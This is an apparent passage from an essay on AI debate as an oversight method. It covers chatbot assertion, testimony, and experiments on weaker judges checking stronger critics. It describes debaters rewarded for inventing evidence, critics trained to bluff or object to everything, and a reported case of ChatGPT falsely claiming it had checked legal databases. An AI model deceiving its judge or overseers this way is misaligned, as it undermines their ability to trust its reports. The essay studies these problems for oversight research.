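Williams and Bayne think such a view has real support. People keep using chatbots partly because the outputs are often informative. A false sentence counts as an error when a chatbot answers a question but not when it writes fiction, which suggests that it presents only some of its sentences as facts. Chatbots can also defend, explain, and retract what they have said, as people expect of one another.

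Critics object that chatbots do not understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, cannot reason about what their listeners think, and do not relate to the rules of assertion in the right way. Williams and Bayne reply that most of these abilities come in degrees. For example, Marks and Tegmark found internal states in two models that tracked whether statements were true. When they altered these states, the models treated false statements as true, and vice versa. Such states function in some ways like beliefs. However, models still reasoned unreliably about other minds in the tests that Williams and Bayne cite.

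Williams and Bayne call current chatbots proto-asserters and compare them to small children. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she may have little understanding of what her listener believes or of the rules of assertion. They call her a proto-asserter in the same sense that a child who can take a few unsteady steps is a proto-walker.

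Green and Michel (2022) object that it is unclear what performing part of a speech act would mean, since one either promises or doesn't, and the same goes for asserting. This is hard to accept in the case of children, because there seems to be no day on which a child starts to assert. But the term "proto-asserter" is too broad to help a judge predict how a debater will behave. It could apply both to a model that withdraws its errors but cannot explain its claims and to a model that explains all its claims but never withdraws one.

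### What people owe a chatbot

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current models cannot assert because people do not owe them a certain kind of respect. A speaker has "discursive respect" for a listener if she is disposed to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
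2. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives such respect ought to return it.
3. People do not owe it to chatbots. Walking away while a person is in mid-sentence calls for an apology, but closing a browser tab while a chatbot is answering does not.
4. So chatbots do not have discursive respect for people, and are not cooperative speakers.
5. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do, which requires the ability to cooperate.
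6. So chatbots cannot assert.

Almotahari accepts that a reliable chatbot can give people knowledge, but compares this to the signals of macaques. Very young children do not assert in this technical sense either, because adults manage conversations with them and do not hold them to the same standards.

Almotahari's argument is weakest where it moves from what people owe a chatbot to what the chatbot is disposed to do. Almotahari suggests that people owe chatbots nothing because disrespect cannot harm them. But a system could give proper weight to its listener's question, and answer correctly for that reason, even if it could not be harmed. Almotahari would deny that this is discursive respect, since real respect creates an obligation to return it. The system would still do what makes a cooperative speaker useful to a listener. So the argument may show that people have no duty to be polite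 to chatbots without showing that chatbots pass on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from people.

Almotahari counts liars as asserting because they pretend to cooperate. A debater whose side was openly assigned does not even need to pretend, since the judge knows that its task is to win. By this standard, a person in the debater's place would not assert the assigned answer either.

### Speaking for someone else

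If models cannot answer for what they say, perhaps somebody else asserts through them. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he is responsible for the request she makes. Nickel holds that responsibility for a machine's speech similarly lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every fine the system issues.

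Williams and Bayne reply that nobody decides what a general chatbot will say in the way the father decides what his daughter will ask for. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing herself, but chatbots do much more than read scripts. A spokesperson who chooses her own words does assert what her employer thinks, but a chatbot in that role would need the abilities that the proxy view was meant to do without.

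In AI debate, proxy assertion leads to a contradiction. If two copies of a model defend opposite answers on behalf of the developer that runs them, the developer asserts both. Opposing barristers avoid this because they have different clients. A developer could still vouch for the final verdict, or for the answers that a trained model gives to customers.

Löhr argues that the proxy view also fails for ordinary conversation. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, or agrees to turn on the oven and doesn't, Löhr thinks Amazon isn't answerable for that mistake, because it sold a working product that makes errors while it learns. He concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he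 prefers, or accept that chatbots do not speak at all, which would leave no words for what they do.

However, Amazon chose to sell a product that would make such errors, and one could hold the company responsible for that choice without treating it as the speaker. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a different description of conversation with chatbots, as make-believe in which people talk as if a character were answering. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot just a more convincing prop than a calculator, although its abilities are closer to those of a human speaker. They offer their own category, proto-assertion, as another alternative.

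Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom to reject Löhr's preferred solution. On this account, a speaker can undertake a commitment only as a member of a practice whose members challenge one another, impose sanctions, and bear the consequences when they lose their standing. Fenoglio holds that membership depends on how people treat a speaker, so no test of a model's abilities could show that the model is a member. Fenoglio concludes that people carry all of the responsibility in conversations with models.

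Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a place. Debate already has some features of such an institution, because models challenge each other's claims and the verdict has consequences. But people write the rules, and nobody treats a losing debater as having failed an obligation to the judge. Fenoglio's view therefore implies that debaters currently provide material for other people's commitments but make none themselves.

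### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing that it is raining when she asserts it, and then denies believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is reading the first half aloud, because someone reading aloud doesn't vouch for the words.

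*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) used such sentences to test whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The models judged sentences that a character called Robin had sincerely said, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They also judged ordinary sentences ending in "but that's okay" and contradictions ending in "but it isn't", with 200 sentences of each kind.

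Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than the ordinary ones and more often than the contradictions, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording.

The researchers then moved the scenario to a classroom, where a teacher asks pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed. Robin reads this out and adds, "but I don't believe that." As a check, the models also judged "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half was not on the worksheet. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the classroom setting changed the share of sentences that models accepted.

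| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's sentence, nothing read aloud | −4 | +10 |

Most models therefore distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it out. The researchers then tested whether the models did this by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs, and what she was doing. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation. Separately, given something Robin had said, it rated how likely she was to be in each situation.

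In one of the situations, Robin is like a person who has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but is so afraid that she believes it isn't. Nearly all the models thought Robin might say it was unsafe, so they expected her to state her belief rather than what her evidence showed. Most also ruled out her saying that it was safe but that she didn't believe it. Yet when they saw that sentence, many said she might be in this situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. When models from the different families used reasoning, they named between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin would not have used the sentence.

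When the models saw Moore's sentence without any context, 70% of their reasoning texts cited Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief as grounds for rejecting it. The models never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know such sentences are odd but do not work this out from what assertion requires of a speaker. They note that written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their judgments, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. They did not test people on the 12 situations, so it is unclear how consistent a person would be.

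These experiments test how models judge Robin, so they don't show whether models assert anything themselves. They do bear on Williams and Bayne's suggestion that chatbots have an implicit grasp of the rules of assertion. The models could identify which sentences break the rules, but their judgments of speakers and listeners were not consistent with each other, as they should be if both came from the same understanding. The classroom result is mildly encouraging for debates with a model as judge, because it suggests that a model may treat a sentence differently when the context shows that the speaker had to say it. However, reading from a worksheet is much simpler than arguing for an assigned answer.

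### Is losing a debate a sanction?

Debate has rough equivalents of the practices these accounts describe. An opponent can challenge a claim, the debater has to defend it, and the debater earns less reward if it loses. In one version of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's protocol, participants can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. This is an unusual form of Brandom's challenge, because one copy has to defend what another said. If there is a commitment here, it belongs to the model as a whole rather than to one run.

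Loss of reward meets some of Butlin and Viebahn's conditions better than others. Training makes a debater sensitive to the judge's verdicts. But while a person who misleads colleagues loses some of their trust, the judge often keeps no record of a debater's credibility. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the judge never changed, so it evaluated a solver's arguments the same way even after the solver had misled it many times.

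It is harder to settle whether losing reward is bad for the model. An adjustment that makes an output less likely seems to be the same kind of thing as the thermometer's recalibration. A model does not have an interest in winning just because it wins more often after training. It would be better evidence of an interest if the model made sacrifices across many different tasks to protect its record or avoid retraining, since it would then seem to care about something in itself or its environment. Without such evidence, a training penalty is a correction and not a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense.

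The more serious problem for the judge is that training penalises the debater for losing, not for asserting improperly. Suppose a debater assigned a wrong answer wins 20% of the time if it makes only true statements and 60% of the time if it invents a study. Training then penalises honesty. A person who could feel every lost point would face the same incentive, so giving the debater interests would not help. Penalising each false statement the judge discovers would come much closer to enforcing a rule of assertion, and it could work on a system with no interests.

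### The answer and the evidence for it

Moore's sentence suggests a test for which of a debater's statements work as assertions. Suppose a coin toss assigned Bob to defend Bali in the holiday debate, and he says, "Bali is the better choice, but I don't believe that it is." This would be poor tactics, but a judge who knew about the coin toss would understand it, taking the first half as a statement of Bob's assigned position.

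Now suppose Bob says, "The expedited passport service takes two weeks, but I don't believe it does." The judge would be baffled, because Bob offered the two-week figure as a fact to rely on, and the coin toss did not require him to give it. So even if a debater does not assert its assigned answer, it can present its evidence the way people present assertions.

The rules for barristers similarly allow them to argue for a conclusion they reject but forbid them to state known falsehoods. If debaters followed such a rule, two could defend opposite answers without breaking it, as long as both told the truth about their evidence. Developers could then treat an invented study as a violation even when it supports the right answer, without having to treat the defence of a wrong answer as dishonest.

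This rule covers how a judge and a developer should treat a debater's statements. It applies whether or not a model can assert in the full sense, because a false report about a passport service misleads the judge either way.

### Arguing from a supposition

An argument can work without any assertions if the judge can check every step. For example, the critic in the tree-program debate could have said, "Suppose the program is correct. Then for n = 3, s = 3, any tree it prints must have subtree sizes that add up to 3. It prints a tree whose sizes add up to 5. So it is not correct." The critic does not assert the opening supposition, which it sets out to refute. The judge can check the remaining steps by running the program and adding up the sizes, so the critic does not need to vouch for them.

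Prover-estimator debate similarly uses statements that nobody asserts. When Alice offers ten subclaims and exactly one is false, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. By Williamson's rule, he may not assert any of them, just as one may not tell the holder of a lottery ticket that it has lost. He doesn't have to assert them, because the protocol requires only his estimates.

A supposition cannot replace a premise the judge cannot check. For example, a debater might use ten premises to argue that a drug is safe. The judge can verify eight, but the other two report the results of unpublished trials. Valid reasoning would show the judge only that the drug is safe if those two reports are true. To conclude that it is safe, the judge needs a reason to believe the reports, and without other evidence, the only reason is that the debater asserted them.

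## Relying on the speaker instead of the argument

The judge in the drug debate cannot look up the two unpublished trials. The judge could trust the debater's reports, as people trust a colleague who has read something they haven't. The judge could also treat the reports like instrument readings and ask how often this model's reports of that kind turn out to be true. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes this contrast from the philosophers Craig and Fricker. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but with a person they also consider honesty.

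### Taking a speaker's word

Philosophers disagree about why it is reasonable to believe what people say. On one view, testimony is simply evidence. If a friend says the taco truck is open, and she is usually right about such things, then it probably is.

Richard Moran thinks this leaves out what the friend does by telling someone. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he defends the assurance view, on which she takes responsibility for the truth of her statement and so gives her listener a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the view with a man who wants a beer. Anyone who sees him walk to the fridge has evidence that there is beer in it, but if he tells someone that there is, he also gives that person a right to complain if there isn't.

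The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives one argument that assurance is not evidence. A fingerprint shows that somebody was in a shop whether or not he meant to leave it, but nobody can give an assurance by accident. Moran argues separately that if speech were only evidence, listeners should distrust all of it. A detective will stop relying on a footprint if he learns that somebody left it on purpose to make him believe something, and people always speak on purpose, usually to influence what others believe.

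The reviewer replies that how good evidence is depends on why somebody left it. For example, arrows that a hiker scratches on trees for the people behind her are better evidence than her footprints. The reviewer also suggests that an assurance may be a special kind of evidence, because people rarely invite complaints without good grounds for what they say.

Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who hears the friend's remark seems to have as good a reason to believe it as the person addressed, although the friend assured the eavesdropper of nothing. Moran accepts that their reasons are the same. The reviewer explains his position by comparing an assurance to a speed limit, which only the police can enforce but which gives every driver a reason to expect others not to go much faster. This reply brings Moran close to the evidence view, because it explains the value of an assurance by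 what it leads people to expect of the speaker.

On either view, a debater's word gives little reason to believe its answer. Lawlor notes that, for Moran, the special reason to believe a speaker depends on the speaker having acted freely, and a debater with an assigned side did not choose its answer. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that nobody can sanction current models, the right to complain would also have no practical effect.

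Philosophers who hold the evidence view disagree about how much a listener needs to know. Some require independent reasons to think the speaker reliable. Others say that people may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it, which explains how a traveller can take directions from a stranger. But a judge has reason to doubt a debater that earns a reward for winning, and more reason if the other debater contradicts it. Trusting a debater the way the traveller trusts the stranger makes most sense when neither side disputes the report and the opponent could have exposed it if it were false.

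### Text that nobody vouches for

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the blogger TsviBT argues that a sentence from a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The essay is mainly about people who publish a model's text as their own. TsviBT argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text, and may need to respond differently to two identical texts. When people make assertions, they stake their reputations, and others can question them and trace a claim to its source. For example, if Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, tracing the claims might show that both heard it from Eve, so Alice has only one accuser.

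Readers disagreed about how much this matters. One, commenting on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, imagined two posts. The first gives an easily verified 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The second gives Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. Another reader objected that most writing is about the world, so it should be judged by whether it matches the world. A third said devil's advocates are uninteresting for the same reasons as model text, because they give a shallow imitation of a view they don't hold.

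The judge can't verify the veterans' accounts or the reports of the unpublished trials from the text alone. Debate supplies some of what TsviBT finds missing, because an opponent can ask follow-up questions. But the story about Eve applies to debate too. If two copies of a model agree about a trial, they may have learned of it from the same bad source, in which case the second copy's report doesn't independently confirm the first.

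A person can sometimes vouch for a model's text. LessWrong, the discussion site that carried the essay, drew on it for the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks. One author proposed instead declaring that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written every word. The reply was that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of them. A judge in a debate is in a worse position to vouch for a claim, because it turned to the debaters when it could not settle the question alone.

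### Checks that work on people

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus describes five ways people decide whether to believe a source and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them.

| Check | Why it helps with people | Problem with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources usually care about getting things right | They have no concern for truth |
| Style | Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics | They can copy the style without the knowledge |
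| Plausibility | People usually signal when they are guessing | They sound equally sure either way, so the check can only rule claims out |
| Calibration: is the source right about things the reader knows? | A source's knowledge rarely runs out exactly where the reader's does | Good answers on one topic are little guide to the next |
| Sampling: do several sources agree? | Different sources make different mistakes | Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot repeatedly, adds little |

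Magnus also recalls a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT assured the lawyer that it had double-checked legal databases, but it had no way to consult them.

Some of this argument is dated, because Magnus was writing about early versions of ChatGPT and many newer systems can search databases. Magnus also holds that a chatbot has a model only of discourse, not of the world. That is hard to reconcile with Marks and Tegmark's finding that some models have internal states that track whether statements are true. But the warning about style still applies, since models can learn to sound convincing without becoming more accurate.

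Magnus also worries that a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic and the prompt, and shifts as companies change the system. Developers who run debates can reduce this problem by testing the model as people test an instrument. They can stop changing the model, choose one kind of question, and count the model's errors on questions whose answers they know.

### Reading a model like an instrument

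Mallory's fictionalism explains how people could learn from a chatbot even if its outputs meant nothing. Mallory compares chatbots to pocket calculators, which have no intentions and don't know what numerals are, though people talk about asking them for a sum and getting an answer. The philosopher Ernest Sosa similarly describes placing a thermometer somewhere as asking it how warm it is there. Mallory regards such talk as make-believe with a practical purpose. In the same way, someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites others to imagine a boot to help them find a real town.

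Make-believe alone does not produce knowledge. A Ouija board also invites people to imagine that something is answering their questions. A calculator differs because its outputs systematically match the results of arithmetic. Whether a chatbot's outputs match the facts depends on its design and training data, so Mallory offers no general account of when to believe one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) notes that an output can be "correct in the game, false about the world". An invented trial report fits this description if it is just what an expert character would say.

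The comparison with instruments doesn't depend on Mallory's claim that the outputs are literally meaningless, which Grindrod's account contradicts. It is imperfect in other ways, since people can argue with a model but not with an instrument. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both "testimony-based" and "instrument-based" as descriptions of the beliefs people get from these systems, and prefers "technology-based". Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, also finds problems with the instrument category. For a judge, the right category matters less than how often a model produces an output when a claim is true and how often it does so when the claim is false.

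### What an objection shows

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and 40 of them are wrong. A critic decides for itself whether to object, and objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 32 | 12 | 32/44 = 73% |
| Critic agrees | 8 | 48 | 8/56 = 14% |

An objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 40% to about 73%, even if the judge doesn't read it. The critic objects to wrong answers four times as often as to right ones, so by Bayes' rule the odds of error become 40/60 × 80/20 = 8/3.

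Now suppose the developers tell the critic to object every time. It objects to all 40 wrong answers and all 60 right ones, so the chance of error stays at 40%. The objection is no longer a symptom of error because the instruction causes it whether the answer is right or wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a debater that defends one of two answers. If the answers are equally likely to be right and the model picks the right one 80% of the time, the answer it chooses to defend has an 80% chance of being right. If a coin toss picks the answer, the chance is 50%, however capable the model is. An assignment can be evidence about which answer is right only if whoever makes it has relevant information, as when developers tell a model to object only to answers that have failed another test.

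The content of an assigned critic's objections can still inform the judge. Suppose the judge is convinced by 60% of the objections to the 40 wrong answers, but only 30% of the objections to the 60 right ones. That makes 24 convincing objections to wrong answers and 18 to right ones, so a convincing objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 40% to 57%. If the critic had chosen when to object, and the judge were equally good at assessing its objections, a convincing one would raise the chance to 84%, because the critic's choice to object would also be evidence that the answer is wrong.

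### When training changes the reading

Spots are a good sign of measles partly because patients don't choose to have them. A critic's objections are different, because training can change how often the critic objects depending on how the judge responds. An objection is poor evidence of an error if the critic would have made it anyway to influence the judge. Moran's footprint example is a good comparison here, even if it doesn't show that testimony in general isn't evidence.

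Suppose a critic earns one point when the judge rejects an answer and nothing when the judge accepts it. If the judge always accepts an answer when the critic agrees with it, but rejects a quarter of the right answers the critic objects to, the critic earns an average of 0.25 points by objecting to a right answer and nothing by agreeing. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end.

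If training raises the objection rates to 95% for wrong answers and 85% for right ones, then out of 100 answers the critic objects to 38 wrong ones and 51 right ones. An answer the critic objects to now has a 43% chance of being wrong, but a judge using the old rates would still put that chance at 73%. Agreement is still good evidence that an answer is right, with an 18% chance of error, but the critic agrees with only 11 of the 100 answers.

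The judge might notice that the number of objections had risen from 44 to 89. Other changes are harder to spot. On a new set of questions with the same share of wrong answers, the critic might object to 50% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. It would still make 44 objections, but 20 would be to wrong answers and 24 to right ones, so an answer it objected to would have a 45% chance of being wrong. The judge could find this out only by testing the critic on similar questions with known answers. Developers would therefore have to repeat the measurements after further training and for each new kind of question.

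Developers could also reward the critic for agreeing. Suppose agreement earns half a point, and objections succeed against 90% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. To maximize its score, the critic should object only if it thinks the chance of error is above about 38%. But if it finds a subtle error and could convince the judge of it only 40% of the time, it earns more by agreeing. So its agreement would sometimes mean only that it did not expect to persuade the judge.

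Training has changed other outputs that people might treat as evidence. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the standard statement in which chatbots deny being conscious. It was almost absent from the vast body of text that models are first trained on, but common in the small set of example dialogues used to train them later. Šekrst argues that whether such a self-report is evidence of what it describes depends on what it refers to and what caused it. The cause of an objection matters too, because if a reward leads a critic to object to every answer, its objections are not caused by errors.

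### Is this a lesser use of speech?

Treating what someone says as a symptom can seem disrespectful. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson contrasts the attitudes of ordinary relationships, such as resentment of ill will and gratitude for kindness, with the objective attitude of seeing a person as something to manage, treat or train. He says you can talk to someone you see entirely in this way, and even negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him."

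A judge who only counts objections is not reasoning with the critic. The critic may have found a kind of error that nobody knew about, and the judge can't learn what it is from the critic's past record. If a colleague points out a flaw in a plan and the planner replies only that she is right 73% of the time, he misses the chance to understand and fix it.

On the other hand, Strawson says people can use the objective attitude as a resource even with normal adults, for example when making policy, although he doubts that they can keep it up for long. Sommers argues that taking it permanently would be far more acceptable than Strawson feared. Part of what is wrong with taking it towards a person is that people owe one another better, and it is disputed whether they owe models anything similar. The attitude can also help a weak judge, which may be able to count a critic's past errors even if it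 can't assess the critic's arguments.

The earlier figures show when this advantage matters. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for a judge who knows the rates, assesses all three critics' objections equally well, and rejects an answer whenever the available evidence makes it more likely wrong than right.

| Critic | Judge only notes whether the critic objects | Judge also assesses the objection |
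|---|---|---|
| Chooses when to object (80% of wrong answers, 20% of right ones) | 80% | 80% |
| Trained to win (95% and 85%) | 60% | 67.5% |
| Told to object every time | 60% | 66% |

With the first critic, reading the objections never changes the verdict, because the answer is still 60% likely to be wrong even when the objection is unconvincing. This judge would do worse if it ignored the critic's record and relied on its own assessment of the arguments. With the other two critics, the judge can do better than accepting every answer only by considering the content of the objections. The gain would be smaller if training also taught the critic to make bad objections sound convincing.

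Strawson adds that the two attitudes can partly coexist, even in the same situation. A doctor can listen to a patient describe a fall and also notice that the patient's speech is slurred. Similarly, a judge can use a critic's record to estimate the chance of error and then read the objection to learn what the error is.

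## Whether judges check arguments, defer to them or ignore them

The judges in those calculations knew the critic's record and assessed every objection equally well. In experiments, a judge may copy the critic's verdict without checking it, or read both sides and keep its initial opinion. A judge can reach a correct verdict in any of these ways, so its accuracy does not show how it used the debate.

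In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote a story hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested mathematics, programming and logic questions on which the judge, a weaker model, saw everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these questions. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate also did little better than having the judge answer alone, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

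### Five judges who could see all the evidence

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether debate helps such a judge. Their experiment, which included the tree-program debate, used five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on nearly 1,000 programming problems. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Working alone, the two puzzle judges solved only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles.

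Most of the proposed answers were right, so a judge could have scored well on accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called macro-F1. For wrong answers, it counts a rejected wrong answer as a hit, an accepted wrong answer as a miss, and a rejected right answer as a false alarm:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all of them is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 82% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%. A judge that rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 5 of the 70 right ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 81%.

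The table shows how many macro-F1 points debate added over open consultancy. The other columns give the share of wrong verdicts. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight models.

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge's errors, seeing only the answer | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
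| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (programs) | +14.0 | 21.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (programs) | +1.4 | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | −0.2 | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

The three large gains are statistically clear. For the gpt-oss pair and the smaller Qwen pair, the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

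Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. The Gemini judge wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates, and it rarely rejected a right answer in either. On the puzzles, consultancy made judges more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Compared with seeing only the answer, hearing the proposer's defence cut the Opus judge's wrongful rejections from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, but raised its wrongful acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%. On the programs, adding a second consultant, who defended its own answer, instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

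### Better critics and judges who check

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. All five debaters were better at assessing answers than at producing them, including the two whose debates did not help, so this ability does not by itself explain when debate helps. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, or barely better, at classifying the answers.

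The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written verdicts and look for checks the judges had done themselves, such as tracing the program, rederiving the puzzle's rule or building a counterexample. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that contained such checks.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening speech only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
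| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge and the smaller Qwen judge did less checking of their own when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating the critic's statement as testimony to summarise. But accepting testimony means believing the speaker, and the gpt-oss judge seems to have mostly ignored the critic. It was wrong 16.9% of the time, about as often as when it saw only the answer, and would have been wrong 20.3% of the time if it had adopted all the critic's verdicts. Also, 92% of its verdicts were the same in debate as in consultancy.

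In one of its debates, the program set m to 1, doubled it until it was at least n, and printed 4m. When n is 0, the loop never runs, so the program prints 4, but the correct output is 1. In its last speech, the critic correctly said that the program fails on n = 0, but wrongly said that it would print 0. The judge included a table of test cases in its verdict and wrote in the row for n = 0 that the program had a special rule for this case and printed 1, although the program had no such rule. The judge rejected the objection with 99% confidence.

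If the judge had read three lines of code, they would have found that the program did fail, as the critic said, but that the critic was wrong about its output. Although the critic's statement was partly false as testimony, it was good enough to point the judge to something they could check.

Judges can also make mistakes when they check. In another debate, both the proposer and the critic correctly said that a program worked. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did its own check and rejected the program because of an error that would occur when a certain variable was −1, but the line above the one it cited ruled out that case.

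The checking rates come from a single model's labels, and no person has tested those labels. The rates are also based on what judges wrote, which may differ from what produced their verdicts. Still, labelling that was consistently too generous or too strict would not explain the same judge's drop from 82% to 16%.

### Checking or copying

In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. Checking each objection could produce that result, but so would copying the critic's verdict. A judge that checks well should catch some of the critic's mistakes. Yet over about 120 puzzles, the Opus judge made only three fewer errors than its critic, and the Gemini judge only one fewer. Over 976 programs, the Qwen judge made about 14 more errors than its critic. The written checks are therefore the main evidence that these judges did more than defer. The checks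 may have helped the judges confirm good objections, but on balance they did little to correct the critic's mistakes.

Showing judges only the critic's "agree" or "disagree" would help separate the two explanations. If the critic's reasons matter, judges should do worse without them. None of the formats that Elasky and colleagues compared shows the verdict alone, since even the shortest debate includes the critic's reasons.

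Speeches after the critic's opening added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only that opening reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. With the Qwen3-4B judge, the later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the answer to accepting it, but the judge's error rate barely changed. Rebuttals did help a weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, but there training had taught the critic to bluff.

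### Why five pairs cannot settle it

With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which of the two conditions matters, because in both pairs where debate failed, the critic had no real advantage and the judge also checked less. Giving the gpt-oss judge objections from a much better critic could separate the two. If the judge still gained nothing, its failure to check would be the likely cause. Elasky and colleagues say their explanation fits the pairs they tested well but is not an established law.

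The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to find a failing input before rejecting a program. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge's score in consultancy rose from 69.2% to 77.4%. Replacing the judge with the debaters' own model, under the original prompt, reduced the gain to 3.3 points. The debate score stayed between 83% and 85% throughout, so much of the original gain reflected how badly the judge did without a critic. The shorter prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, however.

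A faulty answer key can make a judge's correct decisions look like mistakes. On an earlier set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the rate at which judges accepted wrong programs from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests. In one task, the description implied a list of ten dates from 1 January to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that fitted the description, and the judge correctly endorsed them, but the programs failed the test.

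### People who changed their minds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2026, compares human and model judges. Its 507 human judgments come from five experiments on ten scientific topics that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Finally, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a side, and answered the narrower question again.

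The main result comes from 92 people whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The consultant still raised their confidence by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 points for debate.

The two groups' final accuracies are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The published percentages also imply how many people switched answers, and those counts are more telling:

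| | Debate | Consultancy |
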